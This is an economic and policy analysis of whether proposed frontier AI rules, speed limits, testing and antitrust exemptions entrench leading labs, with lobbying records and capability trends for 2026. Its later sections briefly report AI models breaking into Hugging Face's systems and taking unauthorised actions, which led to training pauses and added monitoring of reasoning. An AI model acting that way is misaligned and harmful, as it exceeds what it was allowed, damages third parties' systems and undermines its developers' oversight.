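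The company has also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first long training run, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Because the rest of the research continues, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI*, though they may have risen for other reasons. Kahn reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and that some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August.

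The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher than Lifland. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it, and that all progress halted during each 14-day wait. Anthropic's promise would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He called this figure optimistic, and Lifland's figures of two to four weeks suggest he was right. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of 360 to 540 days, several times Lifland's estimate. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do, so he wasn't impressed that Amodei supports a longer wait only if it binds everyone.

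These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the claim that the proposals would entrench anyone. If Lifland is roughly right, a 14-day wait would hardly affect competition in either direction. A 90-day wait would slow the frontier by a few months and might help challengers a little. Testing before release could entrench the leading labs much more than the speed limit could, because a new company may have to complete it before earning any income.

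### Limits on how capable a model may be

A lab could cross each of Altman and Brockman's shared limits as soon as it had proved its safeguards, rather than after a fixed time. Amodei's fifth principle would similarly let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Such a limit stops the leader first. Suppose a leading lab reaches it in month 0 and takes six months to prove its safeguards, so it crosses in month 6. A challenger three months behind reaches the limit in month 3. If it also needs six months, it crosses in month 9, still three months behind. If it has a small safety team and needs a year, it crosses in month 15, nine months behind. But if it can reuse most of the leader's published methods and needs only one more month after the leader crosses, it crosses in month 7, one month behind.

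The effect on competition depends on whether companies share what they learn about safety. The first company to attempt a safety proof would pay to find out what regulators accept, as makers of new medical devices did with the FDA. If regulators then published the standard, later companies would benefit. If the first company kept its methods secret, the speed limit could protect it from competitors better than any compliance fee. Open-weight developers would have the hardest time in either case, because they would have to prove that their models stay safe after strangers modify them.

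### Who pays for the regulator

Amodei's August post also supported Demis Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private, member-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a government agency's oversight. An AI version could pay experts more than a government department does, but it would have to decide how to divide its costs among its members.

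Suppose a testing body costs $200 million a year and is funded by ten members: three leading labs with $50 billion in revenue each and seven challengers with $500 million each. If every member pays the same fee, each owes $20 million, which is 4% of a challenger's revenue and 0.04% of a leading lab's. If fees are proportional to revenue, every member pays 0.13%, so a challenger owes about $650,000 and an entrant with no sales owes nothing. Basing fees on revenue removes nearly all of the entrenchment that comes from fees.

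This funding arrangement would still leave a problem of control, because the three leading labs would supply 98% of the budget and might expect the rules to suit them. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms and others for people from outside the industry, and an AI body would need something similar. Otherwise, its members might write standards that describe what the leading labs already do, which challengers would find expensive to copy.

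The White House accord of September imposes much less on anyone. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that didn't sign have no new duties. They could lose business if big customers treat a signature as a mark of quality, but they could presumably adopt the same controls and advertise that instead.

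### Slowing down together, or forming a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Sacks replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

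An agreement to slow down could make the labs richer. Suppose three labs each spend $2 billion on a new frontier model every four months. If they all agree to release one every six months, each saves $2 billion a year, while customers keep paying and wait longer for better models. An antitrust lawsuit filed in September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google harmed their paying subscribers in this way by illegally agreeing to slow AI development (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

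The three labs benefit from the saving only if nobody else takes their customers. If a strong challenger were three months behind and free to continue, they would save their $2 billion but soon lose more than that in sales. A slowdown that binds only its members is therefore a poor way to run a cartel. It works much better if the members can also hold back everyone else, for instance by persuading a chip supplier to stop selling to a faster rival.

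Congress has considered two kinds of antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the narrower one in July. It would let AI developers share information about threats and coordinate defences against dangers such as model theft, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal. Supporters included Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Most of this would help small developers as well as large ones, since a warning about a new attack is at least as useful to a company with a small security team. The sponsors' summary mentions coordinated responses to a loss of control, but not agreements to slow development.

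Representative Bob Latta's version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would explicitly exempt companies that coordinate to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, provided they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed danger. The two authorities could also ask a court to stop them.

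Those are real safeguards, but their drafting has weaknesses. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to sharing information about dangers, not to joint delays. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so a challenger might never learn what its larger competitors had agreed to. Extending the ban to joint delays and publishing a summary of each delay would fix both problems without weakening any honest agreement.

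Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Some people think an exemption is unnecessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether genuine safety cooperation can already be distinguished from other cooperation under existing law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

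A speed limit written into law by Congress would avoid the cartel problem, because the labs wouldn't have to agree with one another. But customers and challengers would also lose the chance to sue over it, as Gans warned about licences in 2023. They would have to rely on Congress to word the coverage correctly, since a limit on "frontier" models alone would narrow the leaders' advantage, while a limit on all large models would preserve it.

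## What the leading labs have asked for, and what their support shows

When Amodei, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on their own companies in November 2026, Sacks called Amodei's version regulatory capture. The charge reflects a common suspicion that companies ask for costly rules only when they expect to benefit. A respectable economic theory supports that suspicion, but it fits some requests much better than others. Most of the leading labs have also opposed strict rules once they were drafted.

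### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) quotes the line in *Law Proofing the Future* while arguing against writing new laws for new technologies. Stigler thought an industry buys regulation from politicians with votes and campaign money. It can outbid the public because a few companies share the gains while many people share the costs. Suppose a rule raises the price of AI subscriptions by $10 a year for 100 million customers. Four companies splitting the extra $1 billion would get $250 million each, which could pay for many lobbyists, while each customer would lose too little to make fighting the rule worthwhile.

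An industry might ask the state for cash, barriers against newcomers, help in keeping prices up, or restrictions on substitutes. Stigler gave the example of butter producers, who wanted the government to suppress margarine. He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways mainly on short journeys, and states where rail journeys were short tended to set tighter limits. States whose farmers owned many trucks tended to set looser ones. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, as they would be if states only wanted to protect their roads.

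Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how rules that benefit some businesses win public support. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because it removes their legal competition for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and big AI developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are sincere, and that people in an industry can share their concerns. It also argues that nobody lobbies for the entrepreneurs who would lose most, because they have not started their companies yet.

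Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists is hard to use as a test of a lab's motives, because both groups support the same laws, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers for profit. A lab can also have both motives. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about safety, and they now own large stakes in a company that would gain from weaker rivals.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture has to specify what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, that the industry wanted the change, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused it. A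 company's approval of a rule doesn't meet any of these conditions.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that builds barriers against rivals from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Sacks accuses the labs of building barriers. A lab with that aim should support demanding rules that challengers can't meet, whereas a lab that only wants to escape regulation should ask for light rules or none.

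### The record, bill by bill

The table follows five companies through four disputes. In the 2025 column, pre-emption means a federal law that overrides state laws.

| Company | Licensing, 2023 | California's SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53 and pre-emption, 2025 | Testing and pacing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For: Altman proposed a licensing agency (May) | Against (August) | For pre-emption (March); did not endorse SB 53 | Changed: backed a mild state bill (July) and proposed shared capability limits (November) |
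| Anthropic | Asked for testing and audits instead (July) | Changed: sought a weaker bill (July), then thought its benefits probably exceeded its costs (August) | Against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (June); for SB 53 (September) | For mandatory testing (June) and a legal speed limit (November) |
| Google | Against a single AI regulator (June) | Against | For pre-emption (March) | Hassabis proposed an industry-funded regulator; signed the White House accord (September) |
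| Microsoft | For: proposed licences for powerful models and large AI data centres (May) | No clear public position | For the ten-year ban, according to the Financial Times (June) | Organised a letter against limits on open-weight models (July) |
| Meta | Against: its chief AI scientist accused rival labs of seeking capture (October) | Against | Called SB 53 a positive step once it was law (September) | Signed the open-weight letter (July) and the White House accord (September) |

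OpenAI's position has shifted the most. Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, when no licensing bill existed. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within two days. TIME magazine reported that June that the company had already lobbied European officials to make the draft less strict. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed much less than a licence, arguing that such rules should be federal. In 2025 it asked the federal government to override state rules in exchange for a voluntary partnership. OpenAI therefore supported strict regulation before there was a bill, then opposed a milder bill. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November have no text yet either, and OpenAI's reaction to a draft will be much better evidence of its position than the proposal.

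SB 1047 is a good test of the theory that leading labs want regulation as a barrier to challengers. It was more demanding than any American frontier law passed since, and it would have given a well-funded challenger the same duties as Google, so labs that wanted a barrier had reason to support it. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it, and Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a proposed new state agency and to stop the attorney general from suing before any harm had occurred. These companies were trying to avoid costs and legal risk rather than keep challengers out, though this may still be corrosive capture, in which firms use their influence to weaken regulation.

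The labs probably opposed SB 1047 only because its exemption placed nearly all the burden on them. Defenders of such laws have argued all along that the burden falls mostly on the leading labs, and that the laws therefore do little to keep competitors out.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows less than the company's admirers think, because the law required little of Anthropic and made less careful competitors do what it was already doing. But those competitors were other large developers, such as Meta and xAI, rather than the smaller challengers that a barrier to entry would be meant to keep out.

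Massachusetts offers a closer comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of the same bill there within weeks of each other. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the attorney general sue for penalties. The version OpenAI endorsed in July had none of these provisions. Both labs sell similar products to similar customers and would gain about equally from keeping challengers out, so that motive can't explain why they disagreed. Anthropic may worry more about the risks. It may also expect to pass the tests more easily, or see the law as good marketing, because it sells itself partly on its reputation for safety.

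Political spending also divides the leading labs. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others. It wants a single national framework in place of state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. Meta had put about $65 million into its own state election groups by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

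By those early figures, the two campaigns against state rules had $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift, although Public First Action had other donors. Brockman gave as an individual, and his interests may differ from OpenAI's. Still, if the state laws protect OpenAI from competition, one of its founders has spent heavily trying to remove that protection. Andreessen Horowitz's role is easier to explain, since it invests in start-ups and has long said that AI rules would crush them.

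### What researchers have measured

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the influence of industry on academics, and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven their influence on the media. The experts' main fear was that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others, not that it would create barriers against start-ups.

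Seventeen interviews can't measure how often any of this happens or whether it works, but they show that people who study the subject closely use "capture" to mean nearly the opposite of what Sacks means.

Thomas Metcalf's 2025 paper on AI safety and regulatory capture is closer to Sacks's view. Metcalf, a philosopher, argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture, partly because regulators depend on the companies for expertise. He reasons from the features of the industry and presents no new data. His argument supports designing a regulator carefully as much as it supports not having one.

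In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge analyse how companies use the language and tools of safety to resist oversight. Some privacy techniques, for example, can help a company argue that data law doesn't apply to what it does. Published evaluations and content policies can persuade officials that voluntary commitments are enough. Yew and Judge work from legal analysis and examples, so they show how the method works but not how common it is. Their argument concerns safety talk that replaces binding rules, so it applies better to the White House accord, which the labs carry out and police themselves, than to Amodei's request for tests that could block his products.

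The largest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments that companies and others submitted on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. It investigated whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical material, which scholars call information capture. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers compared commenters after adjusting for comment length.

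Businesses cited fewer sources than almost every other group. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, and 38 of the 779 commenters, ten of them businesses, produced 55% of all self-citations. The paper says at one point in its discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but in its table, 16% of the research works businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities.

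Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry an information advantage. That seems right, but the conclusion is limited. A regulator may believe what OpenAI says about its own models even if OpenAI cites no sources. The sample also covers businesses of every kind, and the leading labs wrote only a handful of the comments. The study doesn't measure whether comments changed rules, because many of the proposals never became rules. It also doesn't cover private meetings, where companies would presumably ask for favours.

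### Warnings about Chinese models

The labs' defenders have a much harder time with a July 2026 dispute over a cheaper substitute for the labs' own products. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. The model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it four to six months behind the frontier overall. Either way, a company could soon run it without paying an American lab, which made it the kind of substitute that Stigler said an industry wants suppressed, as butter producers did with margarine.

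The next day Dean Ball posted six observations about the model. Ball co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models and had advised the White House on AI. By July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He guessed that the Trump administration would eventually see that its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. He thought this wouldn't require a ban, because regulated companies would stop using the models if agencies issued informal guidance, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. He assumed the government would do some version of this, but said it probably shouldn't go so far that the big cloud companies stopped offering the models.

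Sacks replied that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*. Dellinger distrusts both men, but also reads the post as advice and concludes that Ball was worried about OpenAI's income.

Ball says he was describing what he expected governments to do, including things he wouldn't like. In a later post, which Mowshowitz quotes, he said most of his critics didn't know his earlier writing. He had argued in 2024 that America should lead in open-source AI, had supported open-weight models while working in government, and still stood by both. He thought the most capable open models were approaching the point where they would pose too great a danger to national security, but wrote, "I don't think we're there yet." He said governments would decide the danger was too great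 sooner than he would, because they tolerate less risk. He also said hostile replies had made it effectively impossible to write as he used to, now that people treated his posts as company statements.

His record supports much of this. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written before he joined OpenAI, he judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but said this could change. His July post also undercut his employer's warnings to officials about distillation. He wrote that distillation couldn't explain how good Kimi K3 was.

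But a sincere forecast can also serve as instructions, particularly when the forecaster used to work for the people who might follow them. Mowshowitz, who defends Ball, calls the passage both a prediction and "a subtle hint" about how to do what it predicts. Ball's critics could object, without misreading him, to a policy in which officials frighten customers away from a competitor on weak evidence. By Carpenter and Moss's standards, that policy would be easier to condemn than any frontier law now in force, since nobody claims that the public benefits from poorly founded warnings.

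In a remark that drew less attention in Washington, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because cheap copies near the frontier reduce the return on building it and so discourage investment. Mowshowitz thinks this effect is probably real, though he notes that open releases also help everyone else to build and catch up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) challenges the claim. If Ball is right, driving customers away from open-weight models would both strengthen the leading labs and speed up the frontier. Critics of frontier regulation warn of both effects in the strongest version of their argument, but a campaign against open-weight models is much more likely to cause them than an audit requirement is.

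The companies' conduct was mixed. Axios reported on July 22 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and pointed out that closed labs stand to gain from the scrutiny. IDC (2026), a market research firm, refers to reports that both labs requested limits on open releases that involve unauthorised distillation. This account is second-hand, and asking to punish copying would differ from asking to ban open weights. But a loose definition of distillation could easily cover developers who had copied nothing.

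On July 24, a public letter urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature counts against Sacks's accusation, although signing a popular letter late carries little risk.

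On July 27, Amodei explained his refusal in Anthropic's statement on open weights. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, saying a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He argued that it wouldn't make anyone safer, because the people who would use a model for an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

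Instead of a ban, Amodei supported tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Each of these would also hold Moonshot back. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, so stopping it would widen the leading labs' advantage over one of their strongest challengers. Such a measure can be good policy and still entrench the leaders. His main argument for it, which he has made for years, concerns the Chinese military and surveillance state. But it is awkward for a chief executive to deny seeking protection while supporting chip controls and a distillation crackdown that would greatly hinder his rivals and barely affect his own company.

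Some official warnings did follow. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, over large-scale distillation of American models (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In a joint report of November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China said that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests miss. They also found that the models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers wanted. Their first group of recommendations was to build one, which would do little to help the closed labs.

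*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the distillation allegations had not led the government to add Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies. So Ball's forecast was partly right. But nobody has shown that the labs caused the warnings. The Commerce Department had considered listing Chinese AI developers the year before, and officials who distrust China could have thought of it without OpenAI. On the public evidence, an accusation of capture would fail the last part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but private lobbying leaves few traces, so a charge can fail that test and still be true.

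### The accusers' interests

Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests at stake. Dellinger cites a New York Times count of nearly 500 stakes that Sacks reportedly holds in companies with ties to AI. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the open-weight letter, sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote his long August post in answer to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Ball recalls that while he was in government, many self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups would train models at a subsidy. Stigler counted subsidies among the favours an industry can seek from the state, though he thought a powerful industry would usually rather control entry, because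 newcomers would share in any subsidy.

A financial stake in regulation doesn't make someone's argument about it wrong. Anthropic's revenue no more refutes Amodei's point about biological weapons than Sacks's investments refute his point about queues at a testing agency. Both arguments should be judged on what the rule would do.

### How much a lab's support proves

Some rough arithmetic shows why a lab's support for a light law and its opposition to a demanding one deserve different weight as evidence of its motives. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a lab mainly wants to hold back its rivals. If a lab with that motive has a 70% chance of endorsing a light transparency law, and any other lab has a 60% chance, an endorsement should raise the suspicion only to 54%. If a lab with that motive has a 30% chance of opposing a demanding bill such as SB 1047, and any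 other lab has a 70% chance, opposition should lower the suspicion to 30%. These probabilities are made up, and a reader who thinks SB 1047 would have hurt only the leaders should set the two probabilities of opposing it closer together. But almost any reasonable numbers make endorsing a light law weak evidence in either direction.

Disadvantages that a company knowingly accepts are better evidence of sincerity, but they are harder to find than Anthropic's supporters suggest. In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), republishing a Financial Times analysis, reports that critics blamed the company's own warnings. About five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI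 and Altman. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards. The ban tells us little about Anthropic's motives, because the company probably didn't expect it. The warnings could still have been a sales technique that backfired badly. Anthropic did choose the two-week research delay it has since adopted, but that is a small disadvantage.

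Self-interest and sincere concern can also coexist. Amodei could believe that untested models may kill people and also notice that tests would inconvenience Moonshot. Mixed motives matter most in the details of a bill, where a company can keep the part that addresses the danger and quietly drop the part that protects its competitors.

Congress could learn more about what the labs want from their response to those details than from another essay. A testing bill could exempt businesses that only adapt someone else's model, set fees in proportion to revenue, and require the labs to publish a summary of any joint delay. None of these clauses would weaken the tests, so a lab that mainly wants safety would have little reason to resist them, while one that wanted a barrier to competitors would have to lobby against them and explain why.

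## What has happened to the leading labs and their rivals

AI companies have worked under at least one frontier rule since August 2025, when the European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect. California's law followed in January 2026. Between then and December 2026, the best models improved faster than before, while open-weight challengers stayed about as close to the leaders as they had been. The rules probably had little to do with either trend.

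### The distance to the leaders

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed the best closed models in overall capability by an average of around three months in October 2025. Between January and May 2026 the lag averaged four months, or eight points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on December 3.

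The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has started to widen again.

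A rule that applies only to the leading labs can delay the frontier by no more than their lead, so the delay could be about twice as long in hacking as in AI generally. But a model six months behind can still do harm. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

These lags are weak evidence about entrenchment, because the strongest open-weight challengers are Chinese. A California reporting requirement costs Z.ai or Moonshot little or nothing, and American controls on chip exports hold them back far more. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as the leading Chinese model. Amazon can easily afford compliance staff, so fixed compliance costs can't explain Ergo's lag.

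Revenue is more concentrated than capability. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models, up from 69% in 2023. OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% over the same period, so the three leaders were taking customers from one another as well as gaining share from everyone else. Compliance costs can explain very little of the rise, because the estimate predates California's law and the European duties had applied for only about four months.

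### New money, and companies that stayed away

Investors kept funding challengers after the first rules arrived. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the European duties began, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as its largest backer. Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to build open-weight frontier models, announced $2 billion in October 2025, ten days after California's governor signed SB 53. Raising money was evidently still possible under the rules, but two successes don't show how many other founders failed, or whether these two companies would have raised more without the rules.

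Meta is the best-known example of a developer avoiding a market because of regulation. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable. But its main dispute at the time was over whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away. In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that goes with those duties, though the duties still applied to it. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, so neither decision is an example of a start-up giving up because it can't pay for an audit.

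A convincing case of entrenchment would be a start-up whose board or investors said it moved abroad, trained a smaller model or closed because of a frontier AI law. Someone would still have to check that explanation, because blaming regulation for a failed funding round is more flattering than blaming a weak model.

A model may fall just below a legal compute threshold because its developer wanted to avoid regulation, or because better training methods reduced the compute it needed. Deliberate avoidance would leave a cluster of models just under the threshold and a gap just above it, but too few models are known to be near 10^26 operations to tell whether a cluster is due to chance.

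### A faster frontier

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year.

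METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people take. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If that also holds for the November estimate, horizons are growing between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

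Equal percentage gains in time horizon don't always require equal progress, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made older models' progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain today's pace, because the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

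The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows fast progress. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

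Outsiders can't check much of that assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Progress may be less general than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measures showing acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and labs can easily train models on such tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google. Naam also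 reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt predictions about AI next year, but it doesn't suggest that the frontier has slowed since the rules began.

The critics predicted, in the last step of their argument, that the leading labs would carry on at the same pace or faster. The labs have done so, apparently because of what their own models can now do. The acceleration at Anthropic dates from October 2025, two months after the European duties began, but nobody has suggested how a documentation requirement could double the speed of a lab's research.

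### Slowdowns in 2026 and their causes

Leading labs did interrupt their work several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| Start | What stopped | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | All customers' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Less than three weeks | Government export-control order |
| After the July incident | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Its models broke into Hugging Face |
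| After incidents disclosed in July | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | The company's own safety standard |

OpenAI's pause covered only part of its training. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

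The incident also created work for OpenAI that a count of paused weeks leaves out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the parameters of the model mainly responsible and began using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It also tightened its safeguards because of the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model, which would have been a reason for caution even without the break-in.

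After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended riskier reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the suspended training had resumed by September 1.

The November delay followed no incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but Lifland estimates the real effect at two or three days. Anthropic's other steps may set it back more. Parekh reports that it is moving over 100 technical staff to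 safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, and has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The transfers could slow its research, while the pause in releases mainly reduces its sales.

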